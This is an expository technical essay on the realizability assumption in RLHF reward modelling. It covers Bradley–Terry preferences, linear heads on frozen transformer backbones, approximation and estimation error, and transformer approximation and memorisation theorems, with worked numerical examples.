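# What reward-class realizability means for neural reward models

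## What does it mean to assume that the true reward lies in the model's class?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. It starts from comparisons because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write or grade one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2026), divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and fit a second model, the reward model, to them. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one stage in a longer sequence of training.

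Many theoretical papers prove that, with enough comparisons, the procedure brings the trained language model close to the best achievable one. Most of these proofs assume realizability, meaning that the reward model can represent the true reward, the function that people's preferences reflect. This is a strong and fairly clear assumption for a linear model with ten features, but it is much less obvious what it excludes, if anything, for a transformer with billions of weights.

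### From comparisons to a trained policy

Each item of data consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

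A reward model turns a prompt x and a response y into a single number r(x, y). Its backbone, a pretrained transformer, maps the pair to a feature vector φ(x, y), usually the hidden state at the last token. According to Liu and colleagues, this vector has length 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 8,192 for the 70-billion one. The reward head is a linear layer with weight vector w, so r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y). Developers usually train the backbone and head together, and as Lambert notes, they commonly make only one pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

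To connect scores with labels the method needs a rule for how rewards produce preferences. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(y preferred to y′ given x) = σ( r*(x, y) − r*(x, y′) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r* is the true reward. Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen. The higher-reward response is chosen with probability 73% when the rewards differ by 1, and 95% when they differ by 3. We fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, searching the available functions r for the one with the smallest average of −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ). We call the result r̂.

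The last step trains the language model, now called the policy π, to maximise the expected score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy π_ref, the model from which RLHF starts. This penalty discourages the policy from drifting towards odd responses that the reward model scores wrongly. If the optimisation is exact, π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp( r̂(x, y) / β ).

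### Two assumptions that travel together

The reward class R is the set of all functions that a given reward model and training set-up can output. Realizability means that the true reward r* belongs to R. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the class is finite and "realizable, i.e., R* ∈ R". *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "standard realizability assumption" and states it in terms of parameters, assuming that some setting θ* yields the true reward function. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls it "the key assumption behind this two-stage pipeline".

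All three also assume the Bradley–Terry model, but they introduce it earlier, in the set-up, where a reader looking for the assumptions may well miss it. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) states separate numbered assumptions, with Bradley–Terry data generation as Assumption 1 and realizability by a linear reward as Assumption 2. The separation matters because a richer reward class can fix a failure of realizability but not a failure of Bradley–Terry.

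Suppose annotators prefer response A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 70% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of each preference must equal a difference of rewards, so the three log-odds must sum to zero. Here they are 0.85 each and sum to 2.54, so no scalar reward can produce these labels, however large the class R is. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites the Bradley–Terry model's inability to capture intransitive preferences as the motive for several alternatives to it.

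Preference cycles rule out any scalar reward, but a milder failure can occur even when one exists. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that Bradley–Terry is one of a family of random utility models, in which each judgment is the reward plus noise, and that its logistic function corresponds to Gumbel noise. The usual training loss is a true likelihood only if preferences follow that function. Suppose the noise is Gaussian instead, scaled so that a reward gap of 1 gives a preference of 84%. A gap of 2 then gives 97.7%. The corresponding log-odds are 1.67 and 3.76, but Bradley–Terry requires log-odds to add, which would make the second 3.34. No reward function therefore satisfies the Bradley–Terry equation exactly, even though every annotator is consulting a scalar reward.

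Where Bradley–Terry does hold, it defines the difference r*(x, y) − r*(x, y′) as the log-odds that the annotators, as a population, choose y over y′. The "true" reward in the theorems is therefore a summary of labels, and realizability does not establish whether the responses that annotators favour are better.

Realizability can also be assumed without a scalar reward. In the greedy-sampling paper, Wu and colleagues prove each result twice, once for the Bradley–Terry model and once for a general preference model, in which a function P* gives the probability that one response beats another and need not come from any reward. For the general model, they assume realizability of P* instead, meaning that P* belongs to a class of candidate preference functions.

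### What the class has to contain

Taken literally, r* ∈ R demands more than pairwise data need. Add to r* any term b(x) that depends on the prompt alone, and it cancels from every comparison between two responses to that prompt. It cancels from the policy as well, because exp( b(x) / β ) multiplies the probability of every response by the same factor, which normalisation removes. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, turn this into a formal assumption, weak realizability: there are a function f* in the class and an arbitrary function b* of the prompt such that

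r*(x, y) = f*(x, y) + b*(x).

They place no restrictions on b*, which could be an arbitrarily complicated measure of how hard a question is or how generous annotators feel towards a topic. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) also concludes, by a different route, that the class of preference models can contain the true one even when the reward class does not contain r*.

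An exception relevant to safety is a requirement on the absolute level of reward. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) studies a policy that must give a protected group at least a set level of average reward. Adding b(x) to that group's reward leaves all its comparisons unchanged but can move its average reward above or below the threshold. Such a requirement needs a reward with a fixed origin, which comparisons cannot supply. A requirement relative to the reference policy avoids this problem, but it is a different constraint.

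The assumption therefore still holds if the reward is off by a term that depends only on the prompt, but not if it is off by a scale factor. Halving r* keeps the order of every pair but lowers a preference probability of 73% to 62%. A class that contains r*/2 but not r* fails the assumption, even though r*/2 ranks every pair of responses correctly. The scale also affects the policy, because training on r*/2 with penalty β gives the same result as training on r* with penalty 2β, which keeps the policy closer to the reference policy than intended. A head with unrestricted weights can correct the scale by doubling w, but theorems usually restrict the weights.

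They do so because their proofs need bounded rewards. Both papers by Wu and their co-authors assume that r* lies between 0 and 1, so differences in reward lie between −1 and 1, and preference probabilities between 27% and 73%. Taken literally, the theory excludes the question about the South African president if three in four annotators favour the correct answer. The interval is chosen largely for convenience, and a wider one allows stronger preferences. If rewards lie between −B and B, the strongest possible preference is σ(2B), which is 88% for B = 1 and 98% for B = 2. It never reaches 100%, because that would require an infinite difference in reward. For a prompt such as "what is 7 × 8?", the preference for a right answer over a wrong one comes close to 100%.

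Wider bounds also require more data. When one answer is almost certain to be preferred, the logistic curve is nearly flat, so large changes in reward barely change the probability that can be estimated from the labels. Latham and Moharrami use the smallest slope of the curve on the permitted range, γ = 1 / (2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B)). In their confidence bound, the number of comparisons needed for a given statistical accuracy grows as 1/γ², so raising B from 1 to 2 multiplies that number by about 35. The choice of B is therefore a separate assumption, and someone applying a theorem cannot simply set B very high to be safe.

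### Where the proof uses the assumption

The role of realizability is easiest to see in the argument that maximum likelihood recovers the reward. The version here follows Wu and colleagues' paper on greedy sampling, with slightly different constants.

There are n comparisons. For a reward r, let q_i(r) be the probability it gives to the first response winning comparison i, and let L(r) be the log-likelihood of all n observed labels. Fix one candidate r. Since the labels really come from r*, a candidate whose predictions differ from those of r* should tend to have a lower likelihood, and the proof puts a number on this. In each comparison, the expected square root of the likelihood ratio between r and r* equals 1 − H²/2, where H is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart the two predicted label distributions are. H² is at least the squared difference of the two probabilities. Multiplying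 over comparisons, applying Markov's inequality, and allowing for |R| candidates at once gives the following, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every r in R:

Σ ( q_i(r) − q_i(r*) )² ≤ [ L(r*) − L(r) ] + 2 log( |R| / δ ).

Now put r = r̂, the fitted reward. By construction r̂ has the highest likelihood of any function in R. Because r* is also in R, L(r*) cannot exceed L(r̂). The bracket is zero or negative and drops out:

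Σ ( q_i(r̂) − q_i(r*) )² ≤ 2 log( |R| / δ ).

The remaining steps convert the bound on errors in probability into a guarantee about the policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, the slope of σ is at least 0.197 over the relevant range, so an error in a reward difference is at most about five times the error in the corresponding probability. Squaring gives a factor of about 26, so the sum of squared errors in reward differences is at most about 52 log( |R| / δ ), and the average squared error shrinks as 1/n. A further concentration step extends the bound to new comparisons from the same source. Extending it to the policy requires a coverage assumption, which limits how much more often the policies under study produce a response than the data do. Wu and colleagues conclude that a number of comparisons proportional to log( |R| / δ ) / ε suffices for a policy within ε of the best. For simplicity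 they take R to be finite; for an infinite class, a count of representative functions replaces |R|.

If r* is not in the class R, only one line of the proof fails, the one that drops the bracket L(r*) − L(r̂). The inequality before it requires only that the labels come from r*. The bracket can now be positive because r* may fit the labels better than anything in R. The proof can still compare r̂ with the best-in-class reward r̄, the member of R with the lowest expected loss. Since L(r̂) ≥ L(r̄), the bracket is at most L(r*) − L(r̄), which grows in proportion to n. After division by n, the guarantee is a constant plus a term that shrinks as 1/n. The constant is the average KL divergence between the true label probabilities and those of r̄.

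The same line holds under weak realizability, because f* and r* give every label the same probability and so have equal likelihood. It fails when Bradley–Terry fails. The first inequality still holds if we replace q_i(r*) with the true preference probability, whatever its origin, but no candidate matches that probability. In the proof, then, realizability and Bradley–Terry serve the same purpose of putting the true distribution of labels among the candidates, which may be why papers so readily treat them as one assumption.

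### Approximation error and estimation error

The two terms in the repaired bound correspond to two kinds of error, and a toy case shows how differently they behave. One prompt has three responses, of one, two and three paragraphs. Annotators prefer the middle length, and the true rewards are 0, 1 and 0. The reward model scores a response as w times its number of paragraphs, so it can favor longer responses or shorter ones, but no value of w scores the two-paragraph response above both others.

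With comparisons spread evenly over the three pairs, the best value of w is 0, so the best-in-class reward gives each response in a pair a 1/2 chance of being preferred. Its mean squared error in reward differences is 2/3. This is the approximation error, the distance from r* to the class. With a finite sample, the fitted weight scatters around 0 with variance close to 2/n, which adds an estimation error of about 4/n. The total error is about 2/3 + 4/n, which is 0.687 after 200 comparisons, 0.6669 after 20,000, and never below 2/3.

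If we add the square of the length as a second feature, the model can represent the function 4 × length − length², which scores the three responses 3, 4 and 3. These scores equal r* plus 3, and the constant cancels in differences, so the enlarged class satisfies weak realizability and the approximation error in differences is zero. The estimation error rises to roughly 9.4/n because the same data must now determine two weights. At any realistic sample size, removing the approximation error far outweighs this increase, but with a very large class the estimation error is no longer negligible.

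"Distance to the class" depends on how the gap between a function and r* is measured. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, use the worst case. They take each function's largest gap from r* on any prompt and response, and define the distance as the smallest such value in the class. Lee and colleagues use the average squared gap over prompts and responses from the data source. If a class fits r* closely on everything an annotator will ever read but badly on some string of gibberish, the worst-case error is large and the average error is tiny.

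Both measures compare absolute rewards, which overstates the problem for preference data because a missing prompt term counts fully as error. Lee and colleagues show this effect with a learner that observes numerical rewards and can fit either the rewards themselves or the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. For a finite class under weak realizability, the bound for fitting rewards directly includes twice the average approximation error, while the bound for fitting differences has no such term. Fitting differences can raise the variance for linear classes, however, and neither method is better in every case. But when the labels are comparisons, approximation error should be measured on reward differences.

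Discussions of whether realizability holds in practice sometimes confuse the two errors. Shi and colleagues write that the assumption often fails, and their reasons include that reward models can be much smaller than the policy (6 billion parameters against 175 billion in InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model) and can be poor because preference data is scarce. Scarce data causes estimation error but doesn't affect whether r* is in the class. The size difference is more relevant, but it is suggestive at best, because a policy has to generate good responses while a reward model only has to score them, so a small model may be enough.

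Latham and Moharrami state the limits of their theorem more carefully. They assume a reward that is linear in a fixed, known feature map, which may be a frozen neural network, and they warn that fitting a linear head to such features does not establish realizability. Under misspecification, the error bounds must include an approximation error that "need not vanish with more preference data". Their confidence bound also does not automatically apply when the backbone is trained along with the head. With a frozen backbone, R contains only weighted sums of some thousands of fixed features, whereas with a trainable one it contains every function the network can reach as all its weights vary. The assumption r* ∈ R is therefore far stronger for the frozen model, even though it is written the same way for both.

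## What does the assumption rule out when only a linear head is trained?

Much of the theory of RLHF analyses a reward model with a frozen backbone, so the data determine only the weights of the linear head:

r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y),

where θ is the weight vector written as w above. The idea is older than language models. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, trace it to Springall, who in 1973 modelled a competitor's strength as a linear combination of known covariates. The Bradley–Terry model then becomes ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two covariate vectors. In a reward model, the covariates are the backbone's features.

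### The linear assumption and its guarantee

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that some θ* gives the true reward exactly, so that r*(x, y) = θ* · φ(x, y) for a known φ. They obtain φ by removing the last layer of the pretrained model. They also assume that feature vectors have length at most L, that θ* has length at most B, and that the entries of θ* sum to zero. When every response has its own indicator feature, the sum-to-zero requirement only fixes the reward's arbitrary additive constant. When the features are network activations, it rules out some reward functions, though it removes only one dimension out of thousands.

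Suppose the feature differences in the data span every direction. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ satisfies

average of [ (θ̂ − θ*) · (φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)) ]² ≤ C ( d + log(1/δ) ) / ( γ² n ).

The left side is the mean squared error in reward differences over the n comparisons in the data. On the right, d is the number of features, C is an unspecified constant, and γ is again the smallest slope of the logistic curve on the permitted range.

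The bound's rate is more useful than its numerical value. With 4,096 features, 100,000 comparisons and reward differences of at most 1, d/(γ²n) is about 1.06. A model that gives every response the same score already has a mean squared error of at most 1, so the bound is uninformative unless C is well below 1. With a million comparisons, d/(γ²n) falls to 0.11.

Accurate reward differences on the training data do not guarantee a good policy, even when the assumption holds. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which choosing the highest fitted score has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however many comparisons there are. They propose a pessimistic method that considers every θ within the error bound around θ̂ and chooses the policy whose worst value over that set is highest. Its regret shrinks as √(d/n), multiplied by a term for how well the comparisons cover the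 best policy's features, and they prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. The proof of the regret bound requires θ* to lie inside the set. If no weight vector gives the true reward, the set still tightens around the best-in-class weights as data accumulate, so the method becomes less pessimistic even though the approximation error does not shrink.

The assumption remains in regular use. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adopts it under the name "Linear Realizability". In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) use it to bound the regret of a policy trained on observed rewards rather than comparisons. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes it as "consistently utilized" in recent theory. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement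 Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* defends it on the grounds that developers often freeze a backbone and train a light head, which saves parameters and limits overfitting. These are good reasons to fit a linear head, but as Latham and Moharrami warned, fitting one does not establish realizability.

### Four responses that a linear head cannot score

Suppose someone asks a question in Portuguese, the only language they read. Four answers differ in whether they are correct and whether they are in Portuguese, and the backbone's features are exactly these two properties: (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). A linear head forces

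r(1,1) − r(1,0) = θ₂ = r(0,1) − r(0,0).

Writing in Portuguese must therefore add as much reward to a wrong answer as to a correct one. But this person values only a correct answer that they can read, so the true rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Portuguese should add 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one, and no θ achieves both. Weak realizability does not help, because all four responses answer the same prompt.

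With comparisons spread evenly over the six pairs, the best-fitting head has θ₁ = θ₂ ≈ 0.48 and scores the answers 0, 0.48, 0.48 and 0.97. It ranks the correct Portuguese answer first but gives about half as much reward to two answers that are worth nothing. RLHF on this head with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of a correct but unreadable answer, relative to a wrong and unreadable one, by more than 100, while training on r* would leave those odds unchanged.

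A third feature, equal to the product of the other two, would make this reward linear. A head with a single hidden unit that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) could also represent it. A pretrained transformer computes many such conjunctions, and some weighted sum of its features may well track "correct and in Portuguese". Linear realizability is thus largely an assumption about the backbone, namely that its features already contain the right combinations for every distinction that affects annotators' preferences. Sun and colleagues make a weaker assumption in their theory of small neural networks on a fixed embedding, which is that r* is a sufficiently smooth function of the embedding. This permits the Portuguese example but still gives two responses with identical embeddings the same reward.

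The restriction also applies across prompts. Suppose that adding a safety warning shifts the feature vector by the same amount in an answer about medication and in a joke. With a linear head, the warning must then change the reward by the same amount in both. Two shifts rarely match exactly across thousands of activations, but similar shifts also constrain the reward. If the shifts differ by a vector of length ε, the resulting changes in reward can differ by at most Bε. The bound on θ therefore excludes rewards that assign very different values to changes the backbone represents similarly.

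In the Portuguese example, the best fit still ranks the top answer first, but this is not guaranteed in general. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2024 result by Ge and colleagues on rewards that are linear in the candidates' features. They construct a set of voters who all prefer one candidate to another, almost identical one, yet the best-fitting linear reward ranks the two in the opposite order. This holds for a broad family of losses that includes the Bradley–Terry likelihood.

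### Counting the constraints

The problem in the Portuguese example, which has two features, can persist with a few thousand. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the feature differences in n comparisons. A linear head on d features can produce only the reward differences Xθ, which form a space of at most d dimensions. With 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, this space has at most 4,096 of the 100,000 dimensions, so the true reward differences must satisfy at least 95,904 independent linear equations for the assumption to hold.

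These equations have the same form as the one above but involve more comparisons. Any 4,097 rows of X are linearly dependent, so some weighted sum of those feature differences is zero. Realizability requires the same weighted sum of true reward differences to be zero too. In the Portuguese example, two comparisons were enough to produce such an equation.

All 95,904 equations come from linearity if each response appears in only one comparison, because an unrestricted reward function could then produce any 100,000 differences. Sun and colleagues describe this as the usual case in language-model alignment, with N/2 comparisons for N responses. Where comparisons share responses, some of the equations come from the reward being a scalar, not from linearity. For example, the differences around a triangle of three responses sum to zero for any reward.

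Taken literally, the assumption is therefore very strong, and a reward drawn without regard to the features would satisfy it with probability zero. Approximate versions are much easier to believe. On average, a 4,096-dimensional space captures only 4.1% of the squared length of a randomly oriented vector in 100,000 dimensions. The assumption would still be false if a head accounted for 80% of the squared reward differences, even though that is far more than the 4.1% expected by chance.

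With fewer comparisons than features, the count alone puts no constraints on the reward differences. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, trained a linear head on a frozen Llama-3.2-1B with 2,048 features, using between several hundred and a few thousand comparisons. At 800 comparisons, any set of reward differences can be matched by some head if the feature differences are linearly independent. Many heads then fit, and the difficulty is choosing among them. At 3,200 comparisons, the reward differences must satisfy at least 1,152 equations for a linear head to match them.

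Yao and colleagues assume that θ* has only k non-zero entries, which improves the best possible error rate from d/n to k log(d/k)/n. They therefore penalise the absolute size of the weights. On human-labelled dialogue data, the penalty raised test accuracy by at least 3% and left about 4.5% of the weights non-zero with 800 comparisons and 7.5% with 3,200. Sparse realizability is a stricter assumption than linear realizability, so the gain is better evidence that estimation error was large than that r* is sparse.

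### The deployed model usually belongs to another class

In practice, developers usually train the backbone as well. The sample code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, passes a whole 8-billion-parameter model to the trainer. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that InstructGPT's features could change during reward training, and say they fix φ for simplicity. Yao and colleagues have a similar footnote.

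The theorem's class, the linear functions of the pretrained features, is contained in the deployed model's class, because training could leave the backbone unchanged. If r* is in the theorem's class, it is also in the deployed model's, but r* can be in the deployed model's class without being linear in the pretrained features. The success of fully trained reward models is therefore no evidence for the linear assumption.

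Splitting the data would bring practice closer to the theory. A developer could train the backbone on half of the comparisons, freeze it, and fit a new head on the other half. Because φ would not depend on the second half, the theorem applies if r* is linear in the new features. This is more plausible than linearity in the pretrained features, because the new features have been trained on preference data.

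*RAGCompass* (2026) makes a comparison of this kind for a different task, choosing which search system should handle a query. Roughly twenty head designs on a frozen backbone, with different depths, pooling methods and losses, all scored at most about 0.353. Training the backbone and head together gave 0.360 to 0.362, and a new head on a frozen copy of that trained backbone scored 0.360. On this task the gain came from changing the features, and more elaborate heads on the original backbone did not match it.

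### Experiments with frozen and trained backbones

The most systematic comparison for preferences is *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025). It trained either a three-layer network with under 0.6 million parameters or boosted decision trees on 2,048-dimensional embeddings from a frozen Gemma-2B. It compared these with reward models built on GPT-2 and on Gemma-2B, the latter adapted with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights. Another reward model supplied the labels, with error rates from about 5% to 45%, and the training sets ranged from 500 to 10,000 pairs.

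The embedding-based models beat GPT-2 throughout. They matched the adapted Gemma-2B on prompts that test harmlessness but fell behind it on prompts that test helpfulness, and Gemma-2B benefited more as labels became more numerous and more accurate. With 10,000 pairs, the small network trained in 28 seconds on a CPU, while Gemma-2B took 79 minutes on a GPU. None of these small models was linear, so the comparison tests whether the embedding is informative enough but does not test linearity.

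An older experiment found that the answer can depend on the test set. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) trained on 8,000 pairs and reported these accuracies:

| Test set | Frozen backbone | Trained backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 62.2% | 66.1% |
| HHH Alignment (helpful, honest, harmless) | 68.8% | 65.1% |
| MT-Bench | 67.6% | 67.7% |

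Full training fit the source data better than training only the linear head, but it did worse on one of the two outside benchmarks. The paper attributes the worse result to training on few pairs, which distorts useful pretrained features, and adds that a fully trained model can outperform the frozen one when data are plentiful.

In the most recent study, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) fitted linear heads to frozen Qwen3-VL backbones of 2 to 32 billion parameters to judge text about images. Most of their training pairs needed no annotator because they paired a caption from the web with a copy in which a detail was changed, such as a red fence turned blue. On these pairs, training only the head matched full fine-tuning. On 15,000 curated preference pairs, unfreezing the backbone raised accuracy by 11 points to 61.3%. A likely reason is that a linear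 head can easily detect a changed colour, while curated responses differ in many ways at once.

The choice of layer also mattered. In the 4-billion-parameter model, an intermediate layer beat the last layer by 5.8 points, and the last layer was not the best at any model size. Each layer defines its own linear class, so "linear in the features of the pretrained model" is ambiguous unless the layer is specified. Theory usually uses the last layer, which was the worse choice here. At 32 billion parameters, the linear head scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, above the 65.8% published for GPT-4o. On another benchmark, however, the same backbone scored 4.7 points higher when prompted to write out a judgment than it did with the linear head, so the backbone evidently had relevant information that the head did not extract.

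A reward model with a frozen backbone can have poor accuracy even when its class is large enough. *OR Else* (2026) trained a head with one hidden layer and about a million parameters on a frozen Llama-3.2-1B, compressed to 4 bits. After three passes over 8,000 training pairs, it ordered only 60–61% of those same pairs correctly. A head of that size could in principle come close to memorising them, so the short training run and the dropout are at least as plausible a cause as information missing from the frozen features. *IntelliAsk* (2026) found that a small transformer head worked better than a plain multilayer network on a frozen 20-billion-parameter model, so the design of the head can matter too.

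Some researchers assume this limitation. To create a reward model that could not represent the true reward, Shi and colleagues froze all of GPT-2-large except its last block and a linear head. Their oracle was a fully trained model from the same family.

### What a small gap would show

Pairwise accuracy measures only whether a model puts two responses in the right order. In the Portuguese example, annotators choose at random in three of the six pairs and favour the correct readable answer 73% of the time in the other three, so the true reward has an accuracy of 61.6%. The best linear head also puts the correct readable answer first, so it has the same accuracy even though linear realizability is false. The average log loss does reveal the failure, since it is 0.019 higher for the linear head, but most of these experiments report accuracy.

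Reward models with equal accuracy on a benchmark can still assign different rewards. Li and colleagues trained two linear heads on the same frozen features, using different subsets of the altered captions. The heads scored 59.7% and 60.3% on Multimodal RewardBench. The first scored lower than the second on a test of detecting hallucinations (72.0% against 78.4%) but higher on reasoning (63.4% against 56.8%). A policy trained on these rewards would exploit such differences. *RewardBench 2* (2025) likewise concludes that benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF.

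A small gap also compares two fitted models, neither of which is r*. With 8,000 pairs, the fully trained model could plausibly have enough estimation error to cancel its advantage in approximation. A small gap does support the weaker claim that the frozen features contain most of what is needed to order the pairs in that benchmark.

The trend as data grow is more informative. If r* were linear in the frozen features, a linear head would have no approximation error and only a few thousand weights to estimate, so a fully trained model should not pull steadily ahead of it. In the helpfulness results of Sun and colleagues, the fully trained model does pull steadily ahead. Because their heads were nonlinear, these results also count against the weaker assumption that the reward is a function of the embedding. With at most 10,000 pairs, though, the heads, which were small networks, may not have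 learned a function that the embedding would have allowed.

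## Can a fully trained transformer represent any reward?

When developers train the backbone together with the head, the reward class becomes so large that some transformer may seem certain to represent whatever reward people's preferences reflect, which would make the realizability assumption vacuous. This argument rests on theorems about approximating continuous functions and memorising arbitrary labels.

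### Approximating any continuous reward

A transformer receives a text as a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). Each of its blocks has an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers Universal Approximators of Sequence-to-Sequence Functions?*, studied what a stack of such blocks can compute. With n tokens and vectors of length d, an input X is a d × n table of numbers. Their theorem covers every continuous function f that takes tables from a compact (closed and bounded) set and returns tables of the same size. For any such f, any tolerance ε > 0 and any finite p ≥ 1, there is a transformer g for which

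( ∫ ‖f(X) − g(X)‖ₚᵖ dX )^(1/p) ≤ ε.

For p = 1, the left side is the total absolute error over the domain. The transformer needs positional encodings, which are vectors added to the tokens to mark their positions. The theorem applies to a reward if f puts r*(x, y) in one entry of the last column. Whatever n and d are, each block can have just two attention heads of size one and four hidden units, and only the number of blocks grows.

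The proof divides the domain into cubes of side δ. A continuous function barely changes within a small cube, so a function that is constant on each cube comes close to f. Feed-forward layers round each entry of X down to a multiple of δ, which maps all inputs in a cube to the same grid point. Attention layers then give each grid point its own code, and further feed-forward layers map each code to its value.

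The attention step is the least obvious, because an attention layer compares tokens only in pairs, while the code has to depend on all of them. For example, the word "I" must get different codes in "I am happy" and "I am Bob". The solution uses one layer for each grid value, which raises only the tokens at that value, by 1/δ times the current gap between the largest and smallest entries. Suppose there are two tokens of one number each, and δ = 1/4. If they start at (0.25, 0.5), the first token moves up by 4 × 0.25 to 1.25, and then the second moves up by 4 × 0.75 to 3.5. If they start at (0, 0.5), the second token ends at 6.5. The six possible pairs of distinct values end with largest entries of 3.25, 3.5, 3.75, 6.5, 6.75 and 9.75, so the largest entry identifies the pair. A last attention layer adds a multiple of this entry to every position, so each token carries a code for the whole input.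 These codes ignore word order, which the positional encodings restore.

Because of the lookup table, the construction needs on the order of n(1/δ)^(dn) layers. With one number per token, two cells per axis and texts of 100 tokens, that is 100 × 2^100, or about 10^32. Yun and colleagues show that a parameter count of this order is necessary for functions assumed only to be continuous, because the network has to store a separate value for each cube. They also suspect that fixed-depth transformers, which developers use, cannot compute exact codes of this kind.

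*Transformers Are Universally Consistent* (Ghosh, Bose and Das, 2025) moves from the existence of a good network to the error of a fitted one. It shows that this error tends to zero on a compact domain, with a bound that shrinks as t^(−1/2d), where t is the number of input tokens and d is the vector length. With vectors of length 4,096, halving the bound takes 2^8192 times as many tokens.

### Memorising rewards text by text

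The approximation theorem measures error with an integral over a continuous space. Each token has one of finitely many vectors, so the possible texts are isolated points with no volume in that space, and errors on them don't affect the integral. A transformer could therefore meet the theorem's error bound while being wrong about every possible text.

A discrete argument works better for text because texts of bounded length form a finite set. A network that gives each text its own code and has a large enough lookup table can therefore represent any bounded reward function on those texts, up to rounding error. The reward function need not be smooth.

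Estimates of how many parameters this takes differ widely. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, prove that about √N parameters suffice to store labels for N sequences, and that this is optimal up to logarithmic factors. The result assumes that the token vectors are well separated, as *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) notes. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025), by contrast, finds that some sets of N texts require on the order of N parameters.

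Counting bits explains much of the difference. N arbitrary yes/no labels contain N bits, so √N parameters must hold about √N bits each. For 10 billion texts, that means 100,000 parameters of about 100,000 bits each. Actual weights usually have 16 bits or fewer. At a fixed precision, the number of parameters must grow in proportion to N.

Trained models appear to store less than their weights could hold. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites a measurement of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models trained on random sequences, and argues that limited tuning and compute kept such studies below the true maximum. Even at 3.6 bits, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 25 billion yes/no labels, while the labels from 100,000 comparisons would fill only about 28,000 parameters. If each response appears in only one comparison, a full-size reward model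 can almost certainly represent some reward that fits every label its developers collect. This is the best evidence that realizability is vacuous in practice, but it also means that realizability is hard to test with preference data.

### A network for each reward, but none for all of them

Both kinds of theorem show that every reward has some adequate network. Realizability would be vacuous only if a single network were adequate for every reward, because RLHF guarantees concern a class that developers fix without knowing r*.

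A transformer with seven billion 16-bit weights cannot represent every reward. Its weights contain 112 billion bits, so it can compute at most 2^(1.12 × 10^11) different functions. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3.3 × 10^13 texts of three tokens, and 2^(3.3 × 10^13) ways to label each of them good or bad. The network therefore cannot represent almost all of these labellings. The gap is even larger for the answers that reward models score, which are hundreds or thousands of tokens long.

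People's preferences are much more regular than a random labelling. Paraphrases tend to get similar rewards, and a few general considerations explain many judgments. The count therefore gives no reason to think that r* is outside the class. But it does show that realizability requires r* to be regular enough for this particular network to express it in 112 billion bits.

Developers could also use a larger network whenever they have more data. The theorems then support the claim that the approximation error shrinks as the class grows. This claim is weaker than r* ∈ R, but it is a reasonable basis for a guarantee if there is also a bound on how fast the error shrinks.

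### Approximation errors and the limits of training

A function can be easy to approximate and still lie outside the class, however large the network is. A feed-forward network whose units compute max(0, z) can produce only piecewise linear functions, so it cannot equal z² between 0 and 1. With k pieces of equal width, it can approximate z² on that interval to within 1/(8k²).

The likelihood argument often works even if the class only contains a function close to the true reward r*. When r* is not in the class, the bracket L(r*) − L(r̂) no longer drops out of the bound. But if some function in the class matches every reward difference in the data to within ε, the bracket is at most nε²/8 on average, where n is the number of comparisons. For ε = 0.01 and n = 100,000, this is 1.25, which is negligible next to the term 2 log(|R|/δ) for any large class.

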